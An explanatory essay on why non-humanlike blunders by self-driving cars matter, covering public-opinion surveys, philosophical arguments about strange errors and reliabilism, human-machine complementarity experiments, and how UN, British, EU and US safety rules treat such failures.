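If blunders turn the public against driverless cars, surveys should show more fear after a notorious blunder. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The first figure in the table comes from Dizikes (2017), in *3 Questions*, the next two come from Shariff and colleagues, and the rest come from AAA's later annual surveys.

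| AAA survey | Share afraid to ride | Prominent crashes shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, before October | 78% | |
| October 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash |
| Early 2025 | 61% | |

The rise of 10 points by April 2018 came after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a Tesla driver using Autopilot died, both in March. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) had already named overreaction to accidents as an obstacle to driverless cars in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*. The rise looks like a reaction to the Uber crash, but the figure had fallen by 15 points earlier in 2017, so a change of 10 points is not unusual in this series. Even if the crashes caused the rise, both involved a human who was supposed to be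 supervising, and the survey can't show whether people reacted to the deaths, the coverage or the kind of mistake.

The national surveys show no visible effect from the crash that put Cruise out of business. The largest rise in fear in the later surveys, from 55% to 68%, came before the crash. Three months after it, the figure was two points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The crash may still have had an effect, because fear might otherwise have fallen further. Most Americans also lived far from any robotaxi and may not have followed the story.

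Opinion later improved in San Francisco, where the crash happened. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for driverless cars rose from less than half of voters in September 2023, just before the crash, to about two-thirds in July 2025. By then Cruise no longer operated there, and residents were mainly judging Waymo, whose cars many of them had seen every day or ridden in. Voters evidently did not hold Cruise's blunder against Waymo for long.

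People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more confident in them than people who haven't, according to Slotkin. Riding may well reassure people, since a passenger sees hundreds of uneventful decisions that never make the news. But people who fear the cars are also less likely to ride in them, so riders would be more confident even if riding changed nobody's mind. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from riding by giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and surveying everyone before and after.

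The Cruise case can't be used to measure how much the blunder itself mattered to the public, because people learned about it at the same time as the company's failure to disclose it. In the first three weeks, news coverage was mostly about the initial collision. Most people heard about the dragging on October 24, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Surveys just before and after that date would have measured the combined effect of the two revelations. The disclosure problem stayed in the news because Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, for which it later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

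Waymo's cars driving into closed lanes would make a better test, because the errors were strange and repeated, and nobody was hurt. But annual surveys from before and after 2026 would also reflect the Santa Monica crash, the flooded roads and the publicity around California's freeway ban. No opinion survey has yet isolated the effect of the type of error. A survey could do so by giving randomly chosen people news reports that describe the same injury, the same prompt disclosure and the same safety record, but differ in whether an attentive driver could have made the mistake.

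## Does a system with stranger errors deserve less trust at the same error rate?

People who react strongly to a machine's odd failure may be right to do so, or they may be judging the machine as if it were a person. To find out which, philosophers hold the error rate fixed and ask whether the kind of error should still affect how much people trust the machine.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who labels photographs. Roger almost always labels cubes correctly, but once in a long while he calls one a hippopotamus.

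Most people would then wonder whether Roger knows what a cube is, although his success rate has hardly changed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes a 2020 talk in which Humphreys argued that serious enough errors "can undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about". He was thinking of neural networks, such as the one that classified a panda as a gibbon.

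The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs discussed the example when they introduced the term "strange error." They define a strange error as one caused by a detail in the input that people can't see or would think irrelevant, and whose result people would find wildly wrong if they knew the truth. Ordinary photographs can also produce strange errors, without anyone intending to cause them.

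This definition is narrower than that of a non-humanlike blunder. A robotaxi can make a clear blunder when deciding whether to enter a coned-off lane, which is a yes/no question. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that an answer to a yes/no question can be wildly wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

Their argument has five steps:

1. A few absurd errors can undermine our confidence in someone's other answers, even if they hardly change the person's success rate. Roger is the example.
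2. How far we are justified in believing a source therefore depends on what its errors are like, as well as how many it makes.
3. With people, the number alone is usually enough, because we make the same kinds of error ourselves and already know what they are like.
4. Machine-learning models sometimes make errors of a kind that people don't.
5. The number of errors a model makes therefore doesn't settle how far we are justified in believing it. Anyone who treats the number as they would a person's is assuming that the model errs like a person.

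Rathkopf and Heinrichs think distrusting AI would be as misplaced as trusting it, because both attitudes belong to relationships between people. They want a careful study of its errors instead.

The first step is the weakest. If a real colleague called a cube a hippopotamus, we would suspect a stroke, a drug or a joke, any of which could affect his other answers too. A neural network can't have a stroke, so much of the example's force may come from Roger being human. If it does, anyone who applies the example to machines is projecting human traits onto them. The example still supports a smaller point. Roger evidently doesn't recognise cubes the way we thought he did, so we know less than we thought about when he will next be wrong.

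### Is the error rate all that matters?

Reliabilists could reply that Roger is still an excellent source on cubes. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), this view is appealing partly because reliability can be explained without already relying on ideas such as justification. One can measure a source's reliability by counting its right and wrong answers.

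Rathkopf and Heinrichs illustrate the reply with a cancer doctor who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a machine that gets 990 right. The doctor classifies a patient as eligible for chemotherapy, and the machine classifies her as ineligible. If only the error rate matters, the machine's answer is better justified.

The arithmetic supports the reliabilist, because the machine is right in at least 83% of its disagreements with the doctor, however strange its errors are. When the doctor and the machine disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If the doctor's 50 errors and the machine's 10 never fall on the same patient, they disagree 60 times and the machine is right in 50 of those cases, or 83%. If they share some errors, the machine is right in an even higher share of the disagreements.

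But this patient may not be typical. Suppose the machine's ten errors are all on cases that doctors find easy, while the doctor's 50 are all on hard ones. A doctor who can tell easy cases from hard ones should then overrule the machine on the easy ones and follow it on the rest, and would get all 1,000 right. A reliabilist can accept this by counting errors separately for easy and hard cases.

Any patient belongs to many groups, however. A machine might be right about 99% of all patients, 90% of those over 80 and 60% of those whose scans came from one old scanner. We have a fair idea which groupings matter for a human doctor's accuracy, but the accuracy of a machine that makes strange errors may depend on a grouping that nobody has thought to check.

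Judging by error counts alone can also lead to odd conclusions. People can quickly train pigeons to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, but Ramón Alvarado, a philosopher, argues in the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* that this doesn't justify getting rid of radiologists. A strict reliabilist would have to prefer a pigeon to a radiologist if the pigeon had a better record. That sounds absurd, though perhaps partly because nobody has tested a pigeon on a million X-rays from different hospitals.

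Durán defends a more elaborate reliabilism. He accepts that rare but serious errors are a problem for the theory, but worries that giving up on an algorithm after one such error may do more harm than good. He would first run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, and if it doesn't, it may have been bad luck.

Even a systematic error need not discredit everything an algorithm does. Durán gives the example of face-recognition software that worked well until people began wearing masks in the pandemic. He argues that users should suspend their confidence in it for masked faces and can restore it once someone has adapted the software. But if their original reason for relying on an algorithm was bad, they should stop relying on it. For example, researchers reported about 95% accuracy for a network that sorted photographs of faces into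 criminals and non-criminals. Durán objects that this accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between two sets of photographs, with no theory of why anyone commits crimes.

This seems the best version of the reply, but it requires giving up the idea that a past error count is enough. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as a tendency to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't happened yet. A strange error can then be evidence about that tendency, even if it barely changes the count.

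### When should the kind of error matter?

A fair-minded person could worry about the kind of error for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with prejudice against machines.

One reason to trust such a system less is that nobody may know how bad its errors can get. Experience gives us a rough idea of the worst mistake a competent, sober accountant is likely to make, but we have no such experience with a new machine. Weighting each error by its harm would help, but only with errors that have already happened. Suppose a system makes a $100 million error once in 100,000 decisions. That adds $1,000 to the average cost of a decision, yet a trial of 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing it.

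Humphreys suggested relying only on models whose answers are always within a fixed distance of the truth, measured by people's judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no amount of testing can prove that a model will always stay within that limit. The rule could also force people to replace an accurate model that makes a few strange errors with a less accurate one that doesn't. If the choice were between the machine and the doctor in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's example, choosing the doctor would mean 40 more wrong judgements per 1,000.

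Distance from the truth is also a poor guide to harm. A nurse who misplaces a decimal point in a drug dose makes a very human mistake that may kill someone, while calling a cube a hippopotamus usually hurts nobody.

A second reason for worry is that a past error rate may not hold in new conditions. Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions got 97% of possible poses wrong. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Someone who knows what a school bus looks like will recognise one on its side, so a person's record in ordinary conditions is a much better guide to their performance in unusual ones than the network's record is to its own.

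Strange errors are useful evidence because they can show that a system with a good record relies on a shortcut. Durán mentions a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Separate error rates for each condition would reveal such a shortcut if someone thought to test wolves on grass, but they can't cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

Other people may also be unable to anticipate the machine's errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and get worse with tiredness or distraction. People who make mistakes in calculus are also likely to admit that they don't know much calculus. Others can use such signs to protect themselves. Drivers keep well back from a car that is weaving, and in many countries learners must display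 a special plate. A road worker has no comparable sign that an approaching robotaxi will miss a closure.

Crash statistics already include the collisions that happen because other people misjudged what the vehicle would do. They leave out what people do to avoid collisions, such as a road crew stopping work whenever a robotaxi comes near. Researchers can measure predictability directly, as Dreyfuss and Raux did when they asked people to predict ChatGPT's results. People might get better at predicting a system as they get used to it, which could weaken this reason for caution.

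The last worry is that a whole fleet may share one flaw. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a lane closure every night, and each has a 1% chance of driving into the closed lane. On average, ten cars will drive in each night. If the errors are independent, the number will rarely go above 20. If instead all the cars share a flaw that appears on one night in 100, no cars will drive in on the other 99 nights, but all 1,000 will on the night it appears.

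A statistic on how errors cluster would distinguish the two fleets, but only after the bad night. Waymo's closed-lane entries clustered on a few days, which suggests that real fleets are somewhere between these extremes. Shared flaws also have an advantage, because one repair can fix every car, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

Severity and repetition are worries with humanlike errors too. A fleet that always braked a third of a second late would repeat a humanlike error many times, and some of those errors could be fatal. Strangeness matters more for the other two worries, because it makes a machine harder to anticipate and can be a sign that its record won't carry over to new conditions.

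### Harm with nobody to blame

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes being justified in believing a model's output from being morally justified in acting on it. A hospital might have good reason to believe a model's diagnosis and still owe its patients a warning about how the model can fail.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that strange errors will cause some harm that nobody is to blame for. On most philosophical accounts, people are culpable for harm only if they knew their actions would probably cause it, or would have known if they had made the enquiries they should have. Engineers can't foresee what a particular strange error will be or how bad it will be, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs say they couldn't have found out by making enquiries.

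Rathkopf and Heinrichs would still blame a company that missed ordinary errors because it tested carelessly, or that ignored the general fact that strange errors occur. They would also blame developers and hospitals that hid the problem from patients. But it may be hard to establish who is at fault when one company builds a medical model, another adapts it and a hospital uses it. They therefore recommend exploring ways to compensate victims without first establishing who was at fault, while still pursuing anyone responsible.

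Some hope that a scientific theory will eventually make strange errors easier to anticipate. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls for such a theory of "artifacts", a class that includes the patterns behind strange errors. *The strangest error*, a blog post from HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, rejects the idea. A useful theory would have to predict, without running the model, which patterns it will pick up. The post argues that this would require a justified general rule for learning from experience, which philosophers have failed to find for centuries.

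That demand seems too strict. An engineer who has read about the overturned school bus can predict that odd camera angles will cause errors without being able to predict the label "snowplough". So probably fewer harms are unforeseeable than Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest, and the number falls each time an error becomes known. By November 2026, Waymo had known for months that its cars sometimes entered closed freeway lanes. If one had then hit a road worker in a closed lane, the company could hardly have claimed that the error was unforeseeable.

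The case for compensation without fault doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A company that runs millions of trips can be fairly sure that its cars will eventually injure someone in a way it didn't expect, and can set money aside. The injured person needs the same medical care whether or not an engineer was careless. New Zealand has compensated accident victims without proof of fault since 1974. Companies might take less care if they could pay without admitting fault, so a scheme could charge them more when their machines injure more people.

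### When are different errors better?

All this assumes that the machine works alone. If a person also looks at each case, it can be better for the machine's errors to be unlike the person's, because the two can be more accurate together when they err on different cases. This gain in accuracy is called complementarity.

Suppose a person gets 10% of yes/no cases wrong and a machine gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases (10% of 5%). If the machine errs only where the person does, both are wrong on 5%.

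| Where the machine errs | Both are wrong | They disagree | Share of disagreements in which the machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the person errs | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Independently of the person | 0.5% | 14% | 68% |
| Only where the person is right | 0% | 15% | 67% |

When the person and the machine are both wrong, they agree, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Even if every disagreement were settled correctly, 5% of cases would still be wrong if the machine's errors were as humanlike as possible, which is no better than using the machine alone. Only 0.5% would be wrong if the errors were independent.

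Real referees make mistakes. Someone who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would get 7.5% of cases wrong in every row, which is worse than following the machine. When errors are independent, people have to settle more than 68% of disagreements correctly to improve on the machine. Strange errors therefore give people a chance to do better, but only if they settle enough disagreements correctly.

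Radiologists already face this problem. Curtis Langlotz, a specialist in medical AI, told Smithsonian Magazine that a radiologist will catch some of the 5% of cases a machine misses, because human and machine intelligence are different. In the same article, Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic, wonders how to make sure radiologists accept the machine's answer when it is right and dismiss it when it is wrong.

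A strange wrong answer can be easy to recognise. A supervisor who glanced at the photograph would catch Roger's "hippopotamus", but might have needed a ruler if he had called the cube a slightly elongated box. Error consistency doesn't capture this benefit because it doesn't take into account what the wrong answers were.

Strange errors stop being easy to spot when nobody knows what the right answer looks like. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, contrasts the six-fingered hands drawn by early image generators, which everyone could spot, with errors at the frontier of science. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist, and these can look plausible.

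### Do people make use of the difference?

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether people benefit from advice from a machine whose errors differ from their own. They first had 305 people make one of three yes/no judgements: whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. There were 50 cases for each judgement.

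The researchers then invented decision aids that were equally accurate within each comparison. "Humanlike" aids were wrong on the cases people had found hardest, "anti-humanlike" aids were wrong on the easiest, and a third type erred at random. In the main experiment, 596 other people judged each case, saw the aid's advice and could change their answer. They were told the right answers for the first 25 cases but not for the last 25, when they earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

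People thought the humanlike aids were more useful and more predictable than the anti-humanlike ones. They also estimated the humanlike aids' accuracy about six percentage points higher, although both kinds were equally accurate. When an aid's advice contradicted their first answer, they switched to the advice 43% of the time if the aid was humanlike and 26% of the time if it was anti-humanlike.

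People nonetheless switched to the anti-humanlike aids' advice in 15% of all cases, compared with 11% for the humanlike aids, because the anti-humanlike aids disagreed with them much more often (57% of the time, compared with 26%). Final accuracy was slightly higher with the anti-humanlike aids, but this result was exploratory and only just reached statistical significance. People also got a smaller share of the possible benefit from these aids than from the humanlike ones.

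Complementarity depends most on whether people could tell good advice from bad. The paper's regression estimates imply that people switched at the following rates when an aid contradicted their first answer.

| Type of aid | Took good advice | Took bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike errors | 47% | 34% |
| Random errors | 37% | 21% |
| Anti-humanlike errors | 36% | 12% |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that the type of error helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Yet the gap between how people responded to good and bad advice was widest for the anti-humanlike aids, at 24 percentage points compared with 13 for the humanlike ones. This is probably because anti-humanlike aids gave bad advice on easy cases, where people felt sure of their own answers. For example, someone who can see that a face belongs to a small child will ignore advice that the child is over 21.

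But some of the anti-humanlike errors weren't blunders. One aid for predicting reoffending was only 60% accurate, so it had to be wrong on 20 of the 50 cases, and most people had been right on only 30. Some of its errors must have been on cases that many people also got wrong. The judgements were also fairly hard, with average human accuracy between 59% and 72%, so the experiment can't show how people would treat an aid that was nearly always right but occasionally made absurd errors.

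### Should machines err more like people?

Schneier and Sanders suggest dealing with strange errors either by making them more human or by building checks that suit them. To make errors more human, developers could adapt the training method in which people rate a model's answers, penalising mistakes more heavily when they are harder to understand.

More humanlike errors would let people use the many safeguards they have developed against one another's mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. But humanlike errors would move the machine towards the top row of the complementarity table, where a human partner can't improve on it. This could be worthwhile for a car that shares the road with strangers, but not for a machine that gives radiologists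 a second opinion.

For the second approach, Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. People would find such repetition unbearable. The method works well for random errors. If a model gets a yes/no question wrong 10% of the time at random, the majority of three answers will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if it always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, the majority answer will still be wrong 10% of the time.

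Schneier and Sanders describe language models' errors as seemingly random and spread fairly evenly across subjects. That may have been accurate in January 2025, but the best model's errors in Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families of questions. A separate tool for the weak spot, such as a program that counts objects, would help more with those errors than repeating the question.

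### Why does the checker need time?

A person can catch a strange error only if there is time to check the machine's output before it causes harm. Durán describes a case involving NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. It flagged a patient called Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. The mistake is bizarre, and a doctor who checked her medical history before acting on the score could have caught it.

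Rathkopf now argues that one should judge the whole procedure around a model instead of the model alone. Scientists who use AlphaFold can filter or qualify its predictions before drawing conclusions from them, so a model that sometimes invents structures can still be part of a reliable procedure. He adds that this works only in fields where scientists already know enough to build good filters.

A self-driving car's output is its movement. At 60 mph, a car covers 88 feet a second. Exponent estimated that drivers at night need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard. A human supervisor who took that long would let the car travel 176 to 264 feet before touching the brake. In the Cruise crash, the dragging was over within seconds.

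Durán's test of running an algorithm again to see whether the error recurs is little use when the first failure destroys the system. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán recounts that its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store.

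Software can check faster than people, so a second program that only looked for cones and stopped the car might act in time, provided it didn't fail at the same closures as the first.

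## What do current safety standards say about such failures?

Several rules for driverless cars set the standard at that of a careful human driver, so a mistake that no careful driver would make could breach them even if the fleet's average record were excellent. The result depends on how each rule defines that driver and whether it applies to a fleet's total record or its behaviour in a single situation. The table compares the main tests as of early December 2026.

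| Test | Status | Reference driver | What it judges | Could a blunder breach it despite a good average record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Policy principle, and in effect one of two aims in British law | The drivers a fleet replaces | Totals | Only by doing more harm than the fleet prevents |
| Britain's safety principles | Act passed, principles in draft | A careful and competent driver | Mostly behaviour, plus yearly totals | Probably |
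| UN Regulation 157 | Law in participating countries | A simulated driver who notices and brakes | Single situations | Yes, if timely braking would have prevented a crash |
| New UN rules for full automation | Adopted by a UN forum, not yet binding | A competent and careful driver, as the manufacturer defines one | Evidence about the whole system | Probably |
| US recalls | Law | None | Particular defects | Yes |
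| California permits | Law | None | How safely the cars perform | Yes |
| Waymo's driver model | The company's own yardstick | A simulated driver who is always attentive | Single conflicts | Only if it leads to a conflict |
| Duty of care for computer drivers | Proposal | A reasonable human driver | Single crashes | Yes |
| Consumer expectations | Law in some US states | None | Single product failures | Yes |

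### Positive risk balance

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving helped to popularise the idea of a positive risk balance in 2017, when it argued that governments should license automated systems only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers. The comparison is with whoever would otherwise be driving, including people who are drunk or drowsy.

This test adds up harm and ignores its cause. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance, and a robotaxi fleet seriously injures 15 over the same distance, five of them because its cars drove into closed lanes. The fleet passes easily, and the test doesn't count the times its cars entered closed lanes without hurting anyone.

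Koopman considers positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. His other criteria include whether the cars drive negligently, whether they shift risk from one group of people to another, and whether they are unreasonably dangerous in particular situations. A fleet that was very safe overall but dangerous to road crews could have a positive risk balance and still fail all three of these criteria.

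Regulators also can't wait for a reliable death rate for self-driving cars, because measuring one could take hundreds of billions of miles of driving, according to a 2016 paper that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios. The rules also suggest an overall limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 mph, that would be one death per 250 million miles, about a third of the American road death rate.

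### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads be safer with them than without them. The second aim is in effect a positive risk balance, which is less demanding than the first.

The phrase comes from the law on human drivers, where it is already the benchmark, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The offence is careless driving if someone drives less well than a competent and careful driver would, and dangerous driving if they fall far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. Courts apply these tests to a particular piece of driving, so 30 years without a crash would not be a defence for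 someone who drove through a row of cones.

The 2024 Act is more ambiguous, because it refers to a "level of safety", which could mean how vehicles behave on each occasion or how many people they injure in a year. The government has mostly chosen to judge behaviour. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Among other things, the vehicle should obey traffic law (including temporary restrictions such as roadworks), respond to hazards, behave in ways other people understand, and follow instructions from the emergency services.

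A car that drove between cones into a closed lane would clearly go against the first of these principles, and one that tried to pass a police traffic break would go against the last, even if neither car hurt anyone.

It is less clear that a company would lose its authorisation over one such failure. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves room for judgement. The Act also defines driving legally as having an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a car that entered one closed lane in a million might still qualify. The department expects the principles to help it judge incidents after a vehicle is on the road. The transport secretary must also report every year on the whole fleet's performance.

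The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials are too small to produce reliable figures, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and crash statistics would arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. The department instead assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as them. That is reasonable, but a car could pass every test and still have a rare, bizarre fault.

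In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for machines that never get tired. Members of the public who discussed it in workshops found the phrase somewhat vague, but liked it more once they understood it meant better than average.

The draft narrows the reference driver a little, in that any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding people driving in similar places and circumstances. A foreign robotaxi that misread a British driver's flashing headlights would therefore be compared with local drivers rather than visitors. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding comparison for automated lane keeping, with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

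These principles are still a proposal. The consultation closed on September 9. The final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

The most precise model of a careful driver in current law is the simulated one in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-style roads while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It was not designed for robotaxis, but it shows what happens when regulators define a careful driver in numbers.

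The numbers are in an annex that UNECE labels as guidance. In its basic model, a car in the next lane starts to cut in when it strays more than 0.375 metres from its usual line. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared), which is hard braking on a dry road.

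Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h cuts in ahead of it. The table shows how much the gap between them would shrink with the simulated driver in control.

| Stage | Time | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
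| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is more than ten metres when the other car starts to cut in, the simulated driver avoids a crash. The crash then counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too. If the gap is smaller, the simulated driver hits the other car, so the crash counts as unpreventable and the automated car only has to make it less severe.

The main text also gives its own formula for cut-ins, based on a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. It applies if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the car was 0.3 metres over the lane marking. In this example, the formula gives a gap of roughly 8.5 metres when the movement became visible, so it is slightly stricter than the simulated driver.

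Regulation 157 already forbids some crashes that a careful person would avoid, even if the car's average record is good. A car that handled 10,000 cut-ins perfectly but failed to brake for one that began 15 metres ahead would not comply.

But the simulated driver can only notice another vehicle and brake. It doesn't treat a cut-in as dangerous until the cars are within two seconds of colliding, which in this example means about 11 metres apart. A careful person might see a lorry blocking the next lane, guess that someone will pull out, and slow to 50 km/h, and would then need a gap of only about 4.4 metres. The model would class a cut-in at eight metres as unpreventable, although this driver would avoid it comfortably.

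The current annex has a second model, which can brake gently before a situation becomes critical. It is uncertain whether either model represents real careful drivers. When researchers replayed 38 real near-crashes caused by cut-ins, one of the two models generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision.

The approach works because cut-ins are easy to describe with a few speeds and distances. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, set out the first steps for turning the regulation into a driver model for a traffic simulator. Nobody has a comparable formula for recognising that a lane is closed or that somebody is under the car. For collision risks that its specific conditions don't cover, Regulation 157 uses what a competent and careful driver could do as the standard. A car that drove at a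 road worker might fail that standard, but it wouldn't apply to a car that entered an empty closed lane, because there would be nobody to hit.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's simulated driver is unimpaired and always watching the developing situation that could end in a crash. Its reaction time varies, whereas the basic model in Regulation 157 uses a fixed one. The reaction time begins when another road user does something the driver would not have expected, and it is longer if the danger becomes apparent gradually. This is more realistic, because people react quickly to a car that swerves in front of them and slowly to one that drifts.

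The attentive-driver model is a tougher standard than the average driver. In 2022, Waymo published simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. When responding to someone else's dangerous move, the attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The British consultation on *Automated vehicles* mentions an operator that compares its cars with an "ideal human driver", and says this may be similar to a careful and competent driver under some definitions.

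Like the UN model, though, Waymo's model driver only reacts to other road users. A robotaxi that enters an empty closed lane creates no conflict for the model to respond to, so the car's behavior would never be compared with the model's. Waymo also chose its own model, and no law requires its cars to outperform it.

### The new UN rules for full automation

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. It voted on identical rules twice, once for each of two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The votes produced UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

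Neither Regulation 185 nor Global Technical Regulation 26 is binding yet. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, Regulation 185 takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Global Technical Regulation 26 is the version for countries such as the United States, each of which must decide how much of it to adopt into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

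Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither relies on a single driver model of the kind in Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats this driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain what they mean by it, taking national differences into account. They could compare their system with a reference driver, check it against a list of competent behaviours, or do both.

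Approval depends more on a safety case than on passing set tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Japan's representative described this emphasis as deliberate, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also have a system for managing safety risks and must monitor their vehicles in use. Vehicles must obey traffic rules and respond properly in normal, critical and failure situations, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary (Gardner, 2026).

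A car that drove into a closed lane would break a traffic rule, and its manufacturer could hardly argue that a competent and careful driver would have done the same. But an approval authority might not discover the problem in advance. If the manufacturer's argument relied mainly on a model of reaction times, its evidence could be excellent without covering how the car responds to traffic cones. Letting manufacturers define a careful driver suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the outcome depend on how hard the authority questions that definition.

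The rules on what a car should do after a crash are also unfinished. In September, Britain circulated a list of open questions about the safe state a vehicle should reach after a collision or fault, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). The Cruise car was trying to reach such a state when it dragged the woman along the road.

### Recalls and permits in the United States

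American federal law has no reference driver. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and none of those standards tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA's main power over bad driving by software is the recall. A manufacturer must recall vehicles if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, or of death or injury in a crash.

A good overall record doesn't excuse a dangerous defect. In 1977, a federal appeals court found that steering parts that had broken in old Cadillacs posed an unreasonable risk, despite General Motors' argument that the failures mostly happened at low speed and had injured few people. Similarly, Waymo recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes, although this had caused no injuries.

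A non-humanlike blunder can lead to a recall without anyone having to decide what a human driver would have done. Recall law would also cover a car that braked slightly late, if that was dangerous enough. The weakness of recalls is that they usually start after the defect has appeared on public roads.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and their rules vary a good deal. California's DMV can suspend a company's permit if it finds that the cars are unsafe for the public or pose an unreasonable risk. It did so to Cruise in 2023. Its November 2026 order against Waymo was also based on particular dangerous behaviour and included no finding about the fleet's average safety. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company for each traffic violation by a driverless car, much as they ticket human drivers.

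NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include work zones, encounters with emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, which together cover most of the blunders by Waymo and Cruise. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Would a human driver have been negligent?

Regulators try to keep dangerous cars off the road, and civil courts decide who pays when one injures somebody. An injured person can already sue a robotaxi company for carelessness in designing or testing its cars. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, proposed a simpler approach in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They would treat the automated system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and make its manufacturer responsible when it fails to meet that duty.

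A court would then ask whether a person driving that way in that situation would have been negligent. If so, the company would have to pay for the harm, even if nobody could find the faulty line of code. The company couldn't defend itself by citing its fleet's average record, just as a driver who runs over a pedestrian can't avoid liability by proving that most drivers are worse.

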